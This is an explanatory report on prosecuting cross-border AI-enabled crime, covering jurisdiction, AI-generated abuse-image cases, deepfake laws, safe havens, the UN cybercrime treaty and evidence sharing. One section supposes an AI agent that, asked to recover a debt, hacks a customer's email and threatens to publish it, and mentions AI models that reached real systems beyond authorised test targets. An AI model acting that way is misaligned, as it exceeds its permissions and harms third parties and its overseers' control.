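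Staff at companies that help ransomware victims can also abuse their position. In December 2025, two Americans who had worked for such companies pleaded guilty to carrying out ransomware attacks.

Courts provide some protection when police treat a company's findings as a lead, check them and apply for an order, because a judge can examine the evidence and a defendant can later challenge it. Customers have much less protection when a hosting firm disconnects them voluntarily because INTERPOL or a security company has sent it a list of addresses. They may not know who accused them or where to complain. A sensible minimum would be for police to record who supplied each address, publish how many turned out to be wrong and give the owners a quick way to appeal.

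A further difficulty is that AI companies have to judge intent from a conversation, and an authorised security tester and a criminal may ask for much the same code. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers higher risk. This may be reasonable, but an authorised tester could find his work blocked without learning why. A company can also fail to report a serious offender. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but there appears to be no similar general duty for malware, so police mostly learn of these cases when a company chooses to tell them.

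## Which country can prosecute, and when can none?

After police identify the person behind a fraud or an intrusion, a country still has to prosecute him. Several countries may have the right to do so, but often only one can arrest him. If that country has no law against what he did, or has one and won't enforce it, he will probably never be tried.

### Who can claim the case

The main treaty in force is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in 2001. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Kenya had been invited to join but had not done so. Russia and China are not parties either.

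Article 22 makes some grounds of jurisdiction compulsory and others optional. Every party must be able to try offences committed on its territory, and cannot opt out. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* applies this duty to an attack from abroad on a computer inside the country, so the article includes a version of the effects doctrine. Parties must also be able to try their own nationals for offences abroad if the conduct is a crime where it happened or took place outside any state's territory, but they can opt out of this duty. The convention allows, but does not require, a state to claim jurisdiction because the victim is its national.

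The article does not specify which country has priority. If several have a claim, they are supposed to consult "where appropriate", and a country may decline if it thinks consultation would harm its investigation. They can agree on a single trial or divide the defendants between them. Within the EU, a final judgment in one country normally prevents another from trying the same person for the same acts. No such rule applies worldwide, so a defendant elsewhere may face a second trial.

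In the invented case of the cloned voice, the grounds work out as follows:

- Country A has a strong claim, because the accountant was there when the callers deceived her and her firm lost its money there.
- Country B also has a strong claim, because the callers made the call there. If one of them is a citizen of another country, that country might claim him too.
- Country D can prosecute whoever laundered the money through its bank, and perhaps the callers as well.
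- Countries C and E have weak claims to the fraud itself. The server in C only relayed the call, and the AI company in E only sold a service.

Some states would prosecute a crime that has only a weak link to them. American prosecutors can charge wire fraud when a fraudster sends a message or payment through the United States as an important part of the scheme, even if he and his victim are both abroad.

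Up to six countries might therefore be able to charge the callers, but only B can arrest them while they stay at home. Some countries can try a suspect in his absence. That may help a victim claim compensation, but the court still cannot put the suspect in prison.

The Budapest Convention may also help A less than expected, because its article on fraud covers losses caused by altering data or interfering with a computer system, and a cloned voice that persuades a person may not fit. A might then have to request extradition under an ordinary treaty. The convention's rules on evidence would still apply, because they cover electronic evidence of any crime.

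### Operation Cumberland

Dual criminality is a bigger obstacle in cases about sexual images made with AI than in fraud cases.

Operation Cumberland, which Danish police led and Europol supported, was one of the first international cases about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The main suspect was a Danish man who sold access to images he had made. Customers made a token online payment and received a password, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Danish police arrested him in November 2024. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that police in several countries arrested other suspects simultaneously on 26 February 2025.

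By the time Europol announced the operation, police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them, searched 33 houses and seized 173 devices. Europol later said the platform's community had about 1,500 members, with customers in 29 countries. Its 2026 assessment gives the same totals, so the public record doesn't show what happened to the other 248 suspects. Some may have lived in countries where their conduct was legal, and local police may not yet have got to the rest.

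Europol said the case was "exceptionally challenging for investigators", especially because national laws on these crimes were lacking. It did not say which countries lacked such laws or whether any suspect went free as a result. GZERO Media's *Europe's AI deepfake raid* said the legal basis for the arrests was unclear.

At least some countries used laws they already had. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* says police in Banja Luka arrested a man who had allegedly subscribed through PayPal. They planned to report him to prosecutors for the existing offence of "Exploitation of Children for Pornography". Australian police charged two alleged subscribers under a possession law, according to the Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025).

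Danish law could also cover images of children who do not exist. According to a court record published by Anklagemyndigheden, the Danish prosecution service, prosecutors charged a man in Randers over 36,209 "fictitious" images he had made with AI. They used the ordinary section on sexual material showing people under 18. The record does not link him to Cumberland.

The gap is therefore narrower than Europol's statement suggests, and it matters most where the law requires a real child. Bechrakis (2026), in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Harm*, argues that traditional laws were designed to protect identifiable children, and an image made entirely by software may not show a real child. English law avoided the problem in the 1990s by banning "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs whatever their origin. Hugh Nelson, who sold custom abuse images made with AI (ABC News, *British man sentenced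 to 18 years for using AI*), pleaded guilty to distributing pseudo-photographs, among other offences. His sentence also reflected his encouragement of the rape of a child.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban realistic sexual images of children if no real child was involved and the images were not obscene. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, while allowing charges of making and distributing them. The government appealed. American prosecutors often avoid the issue because the suspect also has images of real children. An Alaskan man who had both kinds pleaded guilty to receiving the images of real children, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alaska Man Who Received Images of Child Pornography and Possessed AI-Generated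 Images*.

Laws differ even within the United Kingdom. *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material within the UK* (2025) found that making or possessing indecent images that do not look realistic is not a crime in Scotland, while Northern Ireland has the strictest law.

### What legislators have done since

On 22 June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on a new directive against child sexual abuse. It makes possessing or distributing instruction manuals for abuse a crime throughout the EU and raises maximum sentences, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, writes in *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) that countries will also have to criminalise designing,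 adapting or supplying AI systems built specifically to make such images. It says the directive closes inconsistencies between countries.

Member states get three years after the EU rules are adopted to change their laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Until then, a suspect's position may depend on where in the EU he lives. Britain announced a similar offence in February 2025, covering people who possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make child abuse images (The Express Tribune, *UK introduces law to criminalise AI-generated child abuse images*, 2025).

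The EU also added a ban to its AI Act, which regulates companies that make or use AI systems. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the ban covers systems intended to make child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the deal, companies had until 2 December to comply, as Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU* reported. A company that breaks the ban faces a large fine from a regulator, but not necessarily prosecution.

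Police have already acted without waiting for the directive. In July 2026, Operation Torch led to 28 arrests in seven European countries, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Abuse at scale*.

### Four laws on sexual deepfakes of adults

Laws on deepfakes of adults vary more because legislators disagree about whether the harm lies in making, sharing or viewing the image. The table compares laws on images made without the person's consent.

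| Jurisdiction | Making the image | Sharing it | Possessing or viewing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crime | Crime | No general offence |
| United States (federal law) | No general offence | Crime if the image looks authentic and the person publishing it intended or caused harm | No general offence |
| Australia (federal law) | No separate offence, but it increases the penalty for sharing | Crime | No general offence |
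| South Korea | Crime | Crime | Crime |

Suppose a man in Seoul makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, shows it to nobody and moves to the United States. He has committed a crime in South Korea with a maximum sentence of seven years. US federal law has no matching offence, so an American court may refuse to extradite him unless prosecutors can rely on a state law. Extradition is more likely if he posted the image online, but his lawyer could still argue that it was too crude to pass as authentic, or that he neither intended nor caused harm.

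An extradition request can also fail because the penalty is too low, even if the act is a crime in both countries. The Budapest Convention, like many extradition treaties, requires a maximum sentence of at least one year in both countries. In 2025, Parliament created the English offence of making such an image and set its maximum sentence below one year.

EU countries have largely stopped requiring dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, before surrendering suspects to each other. Under the European Arrest Warrant, courts do not check it for 32 types of offence, including fraud, computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, if the requesting country can impose at least three years in prison. EU countries also generally surrender their own citizens to each other. A country may still refuse if part of the offence took place on its territory, as is common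 with online crime.

### When an AI agent does something nobody asked for

A person can also escape prosecution if nobody can prove what he intended. Europol expects AI agents to let offenders distance themselves from their crimes. Suppose a businessman tells an agent to recover a debt from a customer, and the agent breaks into the customer's email and threatens to publish what it finds. Whether the businessman has committed a crime depends mainly on what he knew:

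- If he wanted the agent to do this and gave a vague instruction to protect himself, he is guilty. Courts have long convicted people who used a child or a deceived adult to commit a crime, and software is an easier case because nobody else could be to blame.
- If he knew the agent would almost certainly do it, an English jury may conclude that he intended it.
- If he saw a risk and accepted it, German law would usually treat this as a form of intention. English law calls it recklessness, which is enough for the offence of impairing a computer but not for simply gaining unauthorised access.
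- If he never thought about it but should have, he was at most negligent. That is rarely enough for fraud or hacking.

The same businessman could therefore be guilty in Germany of breaking into the email account but innocent in England. The difficult evidence would be his instructions and the agent's logs, especially any earlier warning that the agent had behaved this way.

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed a broader rule as one model. Users and programmers would be liable for any offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their actions, if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. This would make it harder to escape liability by using an AI agent, but it would also punish carelessness almost as if it were intention, which seems too harsh for serious offences. Hallevy also considered holding the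 AI itself liable. Countries have not adopted this idea, and it is unclear what a prison sentence or fine would mean for a program that owns nothing.

No court appears to have convicted anyone of fraud or hacking that an AI agent carried out on its own initiative. The closest cases involve simpler systems. In 2014 two artists in Switzerland gave a program a weekly bitcoin budget to buy random items from a dark web market. They exhibited its purchases, which included ecstasy pills. Prosecutors in St. Gallen seized the exhibition but decided not to charge the artists, because they considered the drugs a reasonable means of starting a public debate. The decision is little guide to how prosecutors would treat someone without an artistic purpose.

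In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. If courts treat AI agents the same way, the person supervising an agent may carry more of the blame than the company that designed it. That would be fair only if that person had a real chance to notice the problem and stop it.

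The AI models that reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026 raise a similar question. The testers had authorised an attack, but not on those targets. A criminal charge would probably require proof that somebody knew the models were likely to leave the test environment and let them run anyway.

### Developers and sellers who expect misuse

Almost everyone who sells a capable AI model knows that some customers will misuse it, but this general knowledge is not normally enough for criminal liability.

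The Japanese programmer Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and games illegally. In 2006, a Kyoto court convicted him of helping users infringe copyright. A higher court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011. It held that a developer can be convicted of this only if he knows and accepts either that a specific infringement is about to happen or that more than an exceptional few users will very probably use the program illegally. The judges did not think Kaneko had accepted this, partly because he had warned users against illegal use.

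Taylor Huddleston, an American programmer, had no such defence. He sold a cheap tool for controlling computers remotely, which had lawful uses, and advertised it on a hacking forum. He admitted that he intended some buyers to use it for break-ins, and in 2018 he was sentenced to 33 months in prison. British law may make a conviction easier, since it covers anyone who supplies a program believing it is likely to be used for a computer offence.

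These cases suggest that the seller of a criminal chatbot is at real risk if prosecutors can show whom he advertised to and what he told them. A company with many millions of ordinary customers probably is not, but that could change if police told it that a particular customer was running a fraud and it kept serving him, because it would then know about a specific crime. Under the EU's ban on nudification apps, by contrast, a regulator can act against a company with inadequate safety measures without proving that anyone there wanted the images to be made.

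### Safe havens

A safe haven is a country where foreign prosecutors cannot, in practice, reach suspects. Some countries, including Russia, China and, with few exceptions, Germany, refuse to extradite their own citizens. A party to the Budapest Convention that refuses extradition because of a suspect's nationality must submit the case to its own prosecutors and treat it as seriously as a comparable domestic case.

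The Council of Europe's explanatory report sets out gaps in the duty. It applies only if the other country requested extradition and then asked for a local prosecution. It does not apply if extradition was refused for another reason, such as the political nature of the offence. It also does not bind countries outside the convention, such as Russia. Even a willing prosecutor may struggle when the victims, records and investigating officers are all abroad.

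Some governments deliberately protect suspects. In December 2019 American prosecutors charged Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Russian hacking group Evil Corp, over malware used to steal money from bank accounts. The US government offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, but no country appears to have arrested him. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that his father-in-law, a former official of the Russian security service FSB, had used his influence to keep Russian authorities away from the group's leading members.

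Elsewhere the government may want to act but be unable to. In parts of Myanmar near the Thai border, armed groups control the land under scam centres, so a warrant from the national courts may achieve nothing. Corruption can have a similar effect in a country with working courts. Alice Guo was mayor of Bamban, a town in the Philippines, when police raided a large scam centre there in March 2024. Investigators linked her to the site, and she fled abroad. Indonesia caught her that September and deported her, and in November 2025 a Philippine court sentenced her to life in prison for human trafficking.

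Deportation is often quicker than extradition, because a government only has to show that a foreigner has no right to stay. It also gives the suspect fewer chances to object. Either way, the country holding a suspect has considerable freedom to choose where to send him. Cambodia, for example, sent Chen Zhi to China.

A safe haven protects a suspect only while he stays there. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, stole card details from American businesses and sold them. In July 2014 he went on holiday to the Maldives, which had no extradition treaty with the United States. The local authorities handed him over anyway, and American agents flew him to Guam. Russia called it a kidnapping, but an American judge allowed the trial to proceed. In 2017 Seleznev received a 27-year sentence for crimes that had cost banks more than $169 million. He had served about ten years, counting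 from his arrest, when the United States returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

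## Would the UN cybercrime treaty close the gaps?

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would close some gaps, mainly for countries outside the Budapest Convention. It covers deepfake fraud, and countries without an extradition treaty could use it as a legal basis for surrendering suspects. But it is not yet in force, and although one of its stated aims is to "deny safe havens to those who engage in cybercrime", a government could still choose to protect a suspect.

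### What the treaty requires

A country that joins must make certain acts crimes under its own law. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, these include attacks on computers and online fraud, and also:

- forgery, meaning the creation of false data so that people will treat them as genuine for legal purposes (Article 12);
- making, sharing or possessing child sexual abuse material online, and grooming a child (Articles 14 and 15);
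- sharing an adult's intimate images without consent (Article 16);
- laundering the proceeds of crime (Article 17).

It must also give its investigators the power to make a company preserve or hand over data, to search computers and, for serious crimes, to intercept communications. Most of these powers extend to electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes committed without a computer.

The duty to help other countries is narrower. It covers the treaty's own offences and electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Police investigating a murder could therefore use the treaty to request a suspect's messages. Walker and Oliveira write in *The final call* (2024) that sharing electronic evidence was the main objective of many negotiating countries.

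Under Article 41, each country must have a contact point available 24 hours a day. In the hypothetical voice-cloning case, a detective in country A could ask country E's contact point that night to have the AI company preserve its records. E could not refuse just because the conduct is legal there, unless it had reserved the right to do so for crimes outside the treaty's list. The company would then have to keep the records for at least 60 days while A prepared a formal request to see them.

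This would help with a problem Europol describes, that providers have often deleted data by the time investigators ask. It would not make E hand the records over any sooner. E could also refuse A's formal request on several grounds:

- The conduct is not a crime in E.
- Helping would harm E's sovereignty, security or other essential interests.
- E's own law would forbid its police to do the same thing in a similar domestic case.
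- E has substantial grounds to believe that A wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or a similar reason.

E must give reasons for any refusal.

### How it differs from the Budapest Convention

The drafters borrowed heavily from the Budapest Convention. A comparison by the Council of Europe sets the two texts side by side, and some of the definitions are almost identical. The main differences are these:

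| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Council of Europe members and countries that helped draft it; others need an invitation that all parties accept | Any country |
| Fraud | Losses caused by altering data or interfering with a computer | Also losses caused by deceiving a person |
| Other offences | Includes copyright infringement | Includes grooming, sharing intimate images and money laundering |
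| Electronic evidence | Any crime | The treaty's offences and crimes with a maximum of at least four years |
| Political offences | An express reason to refuse help | No express reason, but a country can refuse if the aim is to punish political opinions |
| Safeguards on police powers | National law, human rights obligations and proportionality | The same, plus a right to an effective remedy where appropriate |

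On paper, the UN treaty's duty to share evidence is narrower than the Budapest Convention's, and its safeguards are in some ways fuller. The UN treaty has a general human rights article, and its Article 36 lets a country withhold personal data if sending it would break that country's data protection law. The main reason to worry more about the UN treaty is who may join. Both treaties tie their safeguards to each country's existing human rights obligations, which vary. China, for example, has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

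The wider membership is also the treaty's main attraction. China, Russia, Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam have all signed it, and none of them is a party to the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty can also serve as the legal basis for surrendering suspects when a country will not extradite without a treaty.

The UN treaty does less about governments that protect their own citizens. Much like the Budapest Convention, it requires a country that refuses to extradite a suspect because of their nationality to submit the case to its own prosecutors if asked, but nobody can make those prosecutors bring charges. If Russia ratified the treaty, its prosecutors could open a file on a hacker with powerful relatives and close it for lack of evidence.

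### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the convention and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). A signature shows that a government supports a treaty, but normally the government is bound only if it ratifies. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it needs 37 more. Signing closes on 31 December 2026, but countries can still join after that.

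Seventy-two states signed the treaty at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Reaching 40 ratifications now looks likely to take longer than GI-TOC, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, expected at the time, when it said this "should not take long". Propp points out that national ratification procedures are slow. For example, four years after the Budapest Convention's second protocol, on electronic evidence, opened for signature, it had only four parties and 48 other signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

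The United States has not signed, although GI-TOC reported in 2025 that it had not ruled out doing so. Its absence matters because many of the companies that hold evidence are American. Countries in the Budapest Convention can already use that treaty to ask the United States for help, but joining the UN treaty would give other countries no new claim on American records. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database did not list Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Myanmar as signatories either.

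The database also has the statements the three parties made when they signed or ratified. Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they "contradict the provisions of Islamic Sharia", national law and its social values. Qatar may object less to punishing abuse than to the exceptions the articles allow for consensual sexual images. Either way, another country probably could not use the treaty to ask Qatar to extradite someone who sold AI-made abuse images. That country could still ask for electronic evidence if the crime carried at least four years in prison.

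Azerbaijan used options in the treaty to narrow several offences. It will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder got past security measures and meant to obtain data or had another dishonest purpose. Damaging data is a crime only if it causes serious harm. A similar limit applies to supplying hacking software, so someone in Azerbaijan who sold a chatbot adapted for writing malware might face only a lesser penalty. A foreign request for the seller's extradition could then fail for lack of dual criminality.

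Vietnam declared that the treaty is not directly applicable in its law. It will implement the treaty under its own constitution and laws, on the basis of reciprocity and agreements with other states. It will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Azerbaijan has said that it will use the treaty this way, so the two countries could rely on it for extradition between them once it is in force.

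All three opted out of the paragraph that sends unresolved disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. As things stand, no party could take another to court under the treaty for ignoring it.

Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the Russian government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations.

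### Would it help governments pursue their critics?

Human rights groups, security researchers and many technology companies opposed the treaty or asked for major changes. Their main objection can be set out in steps:

1. Countries must help each other obtain electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.
2. Each country sets its own sentences, and some punish peaceful criticism of the government at least that severely.
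3. A country that receives a request in such a case may refuse it but does not have to.
4. The limits on police powers come mainly from national law, so they are weakest where people most need protection.
5. The treaty will therefore help some governments pursue critics, including critics who use foreign services or live abroad.

Vietnam, one of the treaty's three parties, can imprison people for up to 20 years for spreading propaganda against the state. Russia can impose up to 15 years for spreading false information about its armed forces.

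Supporters reply that no country has to help with such a case. Suppose Vietnam asked Sweden for a blogger's emails. Sweden could refuse because the blogger's conduct is legal there, because Vietnam is trying to punish a political opinion, or because handing over the data would break data protection law. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits suppressing freedoms such as expression or peaceful assembly. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the treaty's secretariat, describes it as "including human rights safeguards".

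These articles probably have some value, since Iran tried to remove several of them. Walker and Oliveira record that Iran forced votes to delete human rights provisions at the final negotiating session and lost every vote.

The reply works well for a country like Sweden, with independent courts and officials who have time to read each request. It works less well if the requesting government hides its purpose, as some have done with Red Notices, because an official can only refuse on grounds of persecution if she has reason to suspect it. An express exception for political offences would not fully solve this, but it would at least prompt officials to check for persecution. Costa Rica signed the treaty even though its delegate had regretted that the text lacked one when negotiators adopted it, according to a transcript published by Digital Watch.

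The safeguards also do little when both governments want to cooperate against a critic. Such governments can already do so without a treaty, but the convention might make their cooperation faster and more respectable.

The domestic powers may be the larger risk. A government that joins must be able to search computers, intercept messages and order companies to keep the interception secret. Article 24 requires safeguards such as review by a judge, but only "as appropriate" and in line with national law. In a country without independent judges, the police may get the new powers without any real check. Many governments already have such powers, so the effect would be greatest in countries that lack them.

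Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* also lists security researchers, journalists and whistleblowers among those whom broad offences could threaten. The article on hacking tools protects authorised testing, but a researcher who finds a flaw without the owner's permission may still commit unauthorised access. Azerbaijan's narrower definition would protect such a researcher if he had no dishonest purpose. Other countries can choose the same wording, and there is a good case for doing so, even though it would also let some intruders escape prosecution.

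Supporters emphasise what countries lose by staying out. In *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), Agusman and Rosandry urge Indonesia to ratify before criminal syndicates outpace the law. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission asked EU governments to approve joining. The case for joining is strongest for countries with many fraud victims and few agreements with the places where the suspects live.

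How well the safeguards work will depend partly on who may report abuses. Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference to review how countries apply it. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on the Conference's rules of procedure. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the disagreement was mainly over Rules 16 and 17, which cover the participation of outside organisations. States disagreed about how long these organisations should stay accredited, when they could speak and whether they could refer to the situation in a particular country.

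The last of these matters most. If an organisation knew that a government had used the treaty against a journalist, it could not describe the case properly without naming the country. Governments could raise the case themselves, but they often avoid criticising a partner whose help they need. Talks on the rules have continued informally since January.

### The fight over a protocol

When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also asked negotiators to draft a supplementary protocol with more offences. Formal talks are due from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission* (2026). A Russian foreign ministry official told the legal news agency RAPSI that the talks would take place in Vienna.

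Russia first proposed the convention but did not get the treaty it wanted. In a 2024 statement, the Russian Federation complained that the draft convention omitted its articles on "the most dangerous types of crimes", especially terrorism and extremism. Russia is trying again with the protocol. Anjum and Abdalla report that its new draft covers these offences and many others, including public disorder, statements about history, drug trafficking and the criminal use of AI. The draft also has a general clause for other intentional unlawful acts that are committed through a computer system and cause substantial harm. Further provisions would extend electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

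China's proposal is narrower but still broad. It covers terrorism, extortion, online gambling and intellectual property offences, and would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. During the original negotiations, China had proposed making it an offence to spread false information, as The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’* reported. The new version adds the use of AI.

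China also wants companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services to be potentially liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using them. The current treaty requires intention, so a hosting firm that deliberately avoids learning what its customers do may escape liability. China's wording could cover that firm, but also an honest one that missed a warning sign. AI companies might count as providers of technical support, depending on the final text. A regulator's fine seems a better response to carelessness than a criminal conviction that other countries would have to help enforce.

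Several governments want proof that a protocol is needed. The EU asks for an evidence-based assessment of gaps and for narrow offences specific to computers. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the crime or existing treaties already cover it. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty duties. The UK proposes a two-part test of whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap.

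The United States considers talks on a protocol to the UN cybercrime treaty premature because nobody has yet used the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support a protocol but want to limit it. Brazil warned against including offences on which countries do not sufficiently agree.

### Does AI leave a gap in the treaty?

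Anjum and Abdalla argue that the convention's neutral wording already applies to many uses of AI. Anjum works for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, so she represents some of the firms that a protocol might burden, but anyone can check the argument against the convention's text.

Article 13, on fraud, covers the accountant's case regardless of how the caller produced the voice. The deception has to happen through an "information and communications technology system", which the treaty defines broadly enough to include a phone or a video call, so the article would also cover the fake meeting in the Arup case.

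Other cases are less straightforward:

| Conduct | Does the treaty require countries to make it a crime? |
|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades an employee to pay | Yes, as fraud |
| The employee becomes suspicious and does not pay | Not as fraud, because countries may choose whether to punish attempts; possibly as forgery |
| A fraudster uses a fake face and identity to apply for a loan | Probably yes, as forgery, even if the lender refuses |
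| A blackmailer threatens to publish a fabricated sexual image | No, because the treaty has no general offence of extortion |
| Someone shares a sexual deepfake of an adult | Doubtful |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a child who does not exist | Yes, but a country may limit the offence to real children |
| Someone spreads a false political story written by AI | No |

It is doubtful whether Article 16 covers sexual deepfakes, because it applies to a "visual recording" of a person that was "private at the time of the recording". The recording can be made "by any means", which might include software. But a fabricated picture does not record anything, and the woman it shows was never in the private situation the article assumes. A court could stretch the definition to cover her, but a defence lawyer would have a good argument against it. The article also covers only sharing, so it would not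 settle the differences between national laws on making such images.

On the UK's test, then, deepfake fraud does not justify a protocol. Extortion may not either, because the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime already covers serious cross-border crimes by groups of three or more people, though it would not cover a blackmailer working alone. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest gap, and a short article could close it by including images that falsely appear to show a real person. The treaty already covers AI-made images of children who do not exist, but lets countries exclude them. A country that has chosen to do so would probably not join a protocol that took this choice away.

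China's proposal on false information would add little against fraud, because Article 13 already covers lies told to get money. It would mainly affect false statements that bring the speaker no money. Some of these are harmful, such as a fake video of an official announcing an evacuation. But in many countries the government would effectively decide what counts as false, and a journalist who used AI to edit an accurate report could be accused. A story written without AI can be just as false and damaging, so it is hard to see why the use of AI should matter.

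Even without a protocol, a request for evidence about such a story might fall under the treaty. If a country punishes false information with four years in prison, it can treat the case as a serious crime and ask other countries for the author's account records. Those countries could refuse for lack of dual criminality. If a protocol required its members to criminalise false information, they could no longer refuse each other on that ground, which may be much of the reason some supporters want one.

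A protocol cannot be adopted quickly, because under Article 62 the Conference cannot consider one until at least 60 countries have joined the convention, and only three have. Adoption would then require consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds of the parties present and voting. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. Only parties to the convention will be able to vote on the protocol, so governments that want a narrow text have a reason to ratify the convention even if they dislike the protocol, although each ratification also brings the total closer to 60.

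## How does evidence held abroad reach an investigator and a court?

The UN convention is not yet in force, so a detective who needs records from abroad has to use another route. Mutual legal assistance can produce almost any kind of evidence, but it often takes most of a year. The faster routes each cover only some countries and some kinds of data. These limits affect ordinary cases as well as large ones, because more than half of criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence in another country, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

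### A formal request, from draft to delivery

In the invented case of the cloned voice, suppose the detective in country A wants to know what the callers typed into the AI service in country E. A request for mutual legal assistance goes through these stages:

1. A prosecutor or judge in A drafts it. The draft has to set out the facts, the offence and its penalty, identify the account and explain why the company probably has the records.
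2. A translator puts it into a language E accepts, and A's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, sends it to E's.
3. E's central authority checks it against the treaty and E's own law, and may ask A for more information.
4. A prosecutor in E asks a court to order the company to produce the records.
5. The company hands them over, and E's authorities check them and send them to A.

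A request may have to wait in a queue at any of these offices. In 2014 a committee of Budapest Convention countries found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. A review group set up by President Obama had put the American average at about ten months, and the European Commission used the same figure when it proposed faster rules in 2018. These numbers are old, and countries that often work together can be much quicker. But *International cooperation on electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* (2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament by the Oireachtas Library & Research Service, still describes the traditional procedure as too slow and ineffective.

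Many delays come from ordinary flaws in the request. The detective may give a display name when the company needs an email address, or ask for "all data" when E's law requires a specific list. Requests to the United States often fail because they don't show probable cause. To get the content of messages from an American company, a U.S. prosecutor needs specific facts showing that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. Many countries let their own police obtain such data on weaker grounds, so their requests leave those facts out.

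E may also refuse because the loss is too small to justify the work, the conduct is legal in E, or the case looks political. Sometimes E agrees, but the company has already deleted the data.

Sending requests electronically would save some time, but a prosecutor in E would still have to read the request and go to court. A new protocol to Europe's mutual assistance convention, published by the UK government (2026), lets each country set conditions for accepting electronic requests.

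### Preserving the data first

The Budapest Convention already provides for urgent preservation requests like those in the UN treaty, with contact points open day and night and the same 60-day minimum. If A's formal request arrives within that time, the data must stay preserved until E decides on it.

A request for evidence held abroad only works if the records still exist. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Later judgments allow countries to require general storage of IP addresses under certain conditions, but don't allow them to require storage of all traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime. The United States has no general retention law for internet companies. How long a record survives therefore depends largely on the company's own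 policy.

Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also mean storing records of the movements and contacts of millions of people whom nobody suspects, and thieves could steal those records. Quickly preserving one suspect's data does much less damage to privacy, so it makes sense to get that working well first.

### The Second Additional Protocol

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) would let police skip some of the stages above. Under Article 7, an authority in A could send an order straight to a company in E for subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details. If the company refused, or didn't answer within 30 days, A would have to go through E's government.

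Under Article 8, A sends its order to E's authorities, who should try to serve it on the company within 45 days. The company then has up to 20 days to produce subscriber information, or 45 for traffic data. Traffic data could therefore take about three months after a complete request arrives, which is still much less than ten months.

Neither article covers content, so obtaining the callers' prompts would normally require mutual legal assistance. But in an emergency, when there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, the two countries' contact points could obtain any stored data without a formal request. A sextortion case in which the victim has threatened suicide might qualify, but the accountant's lost payment would not.

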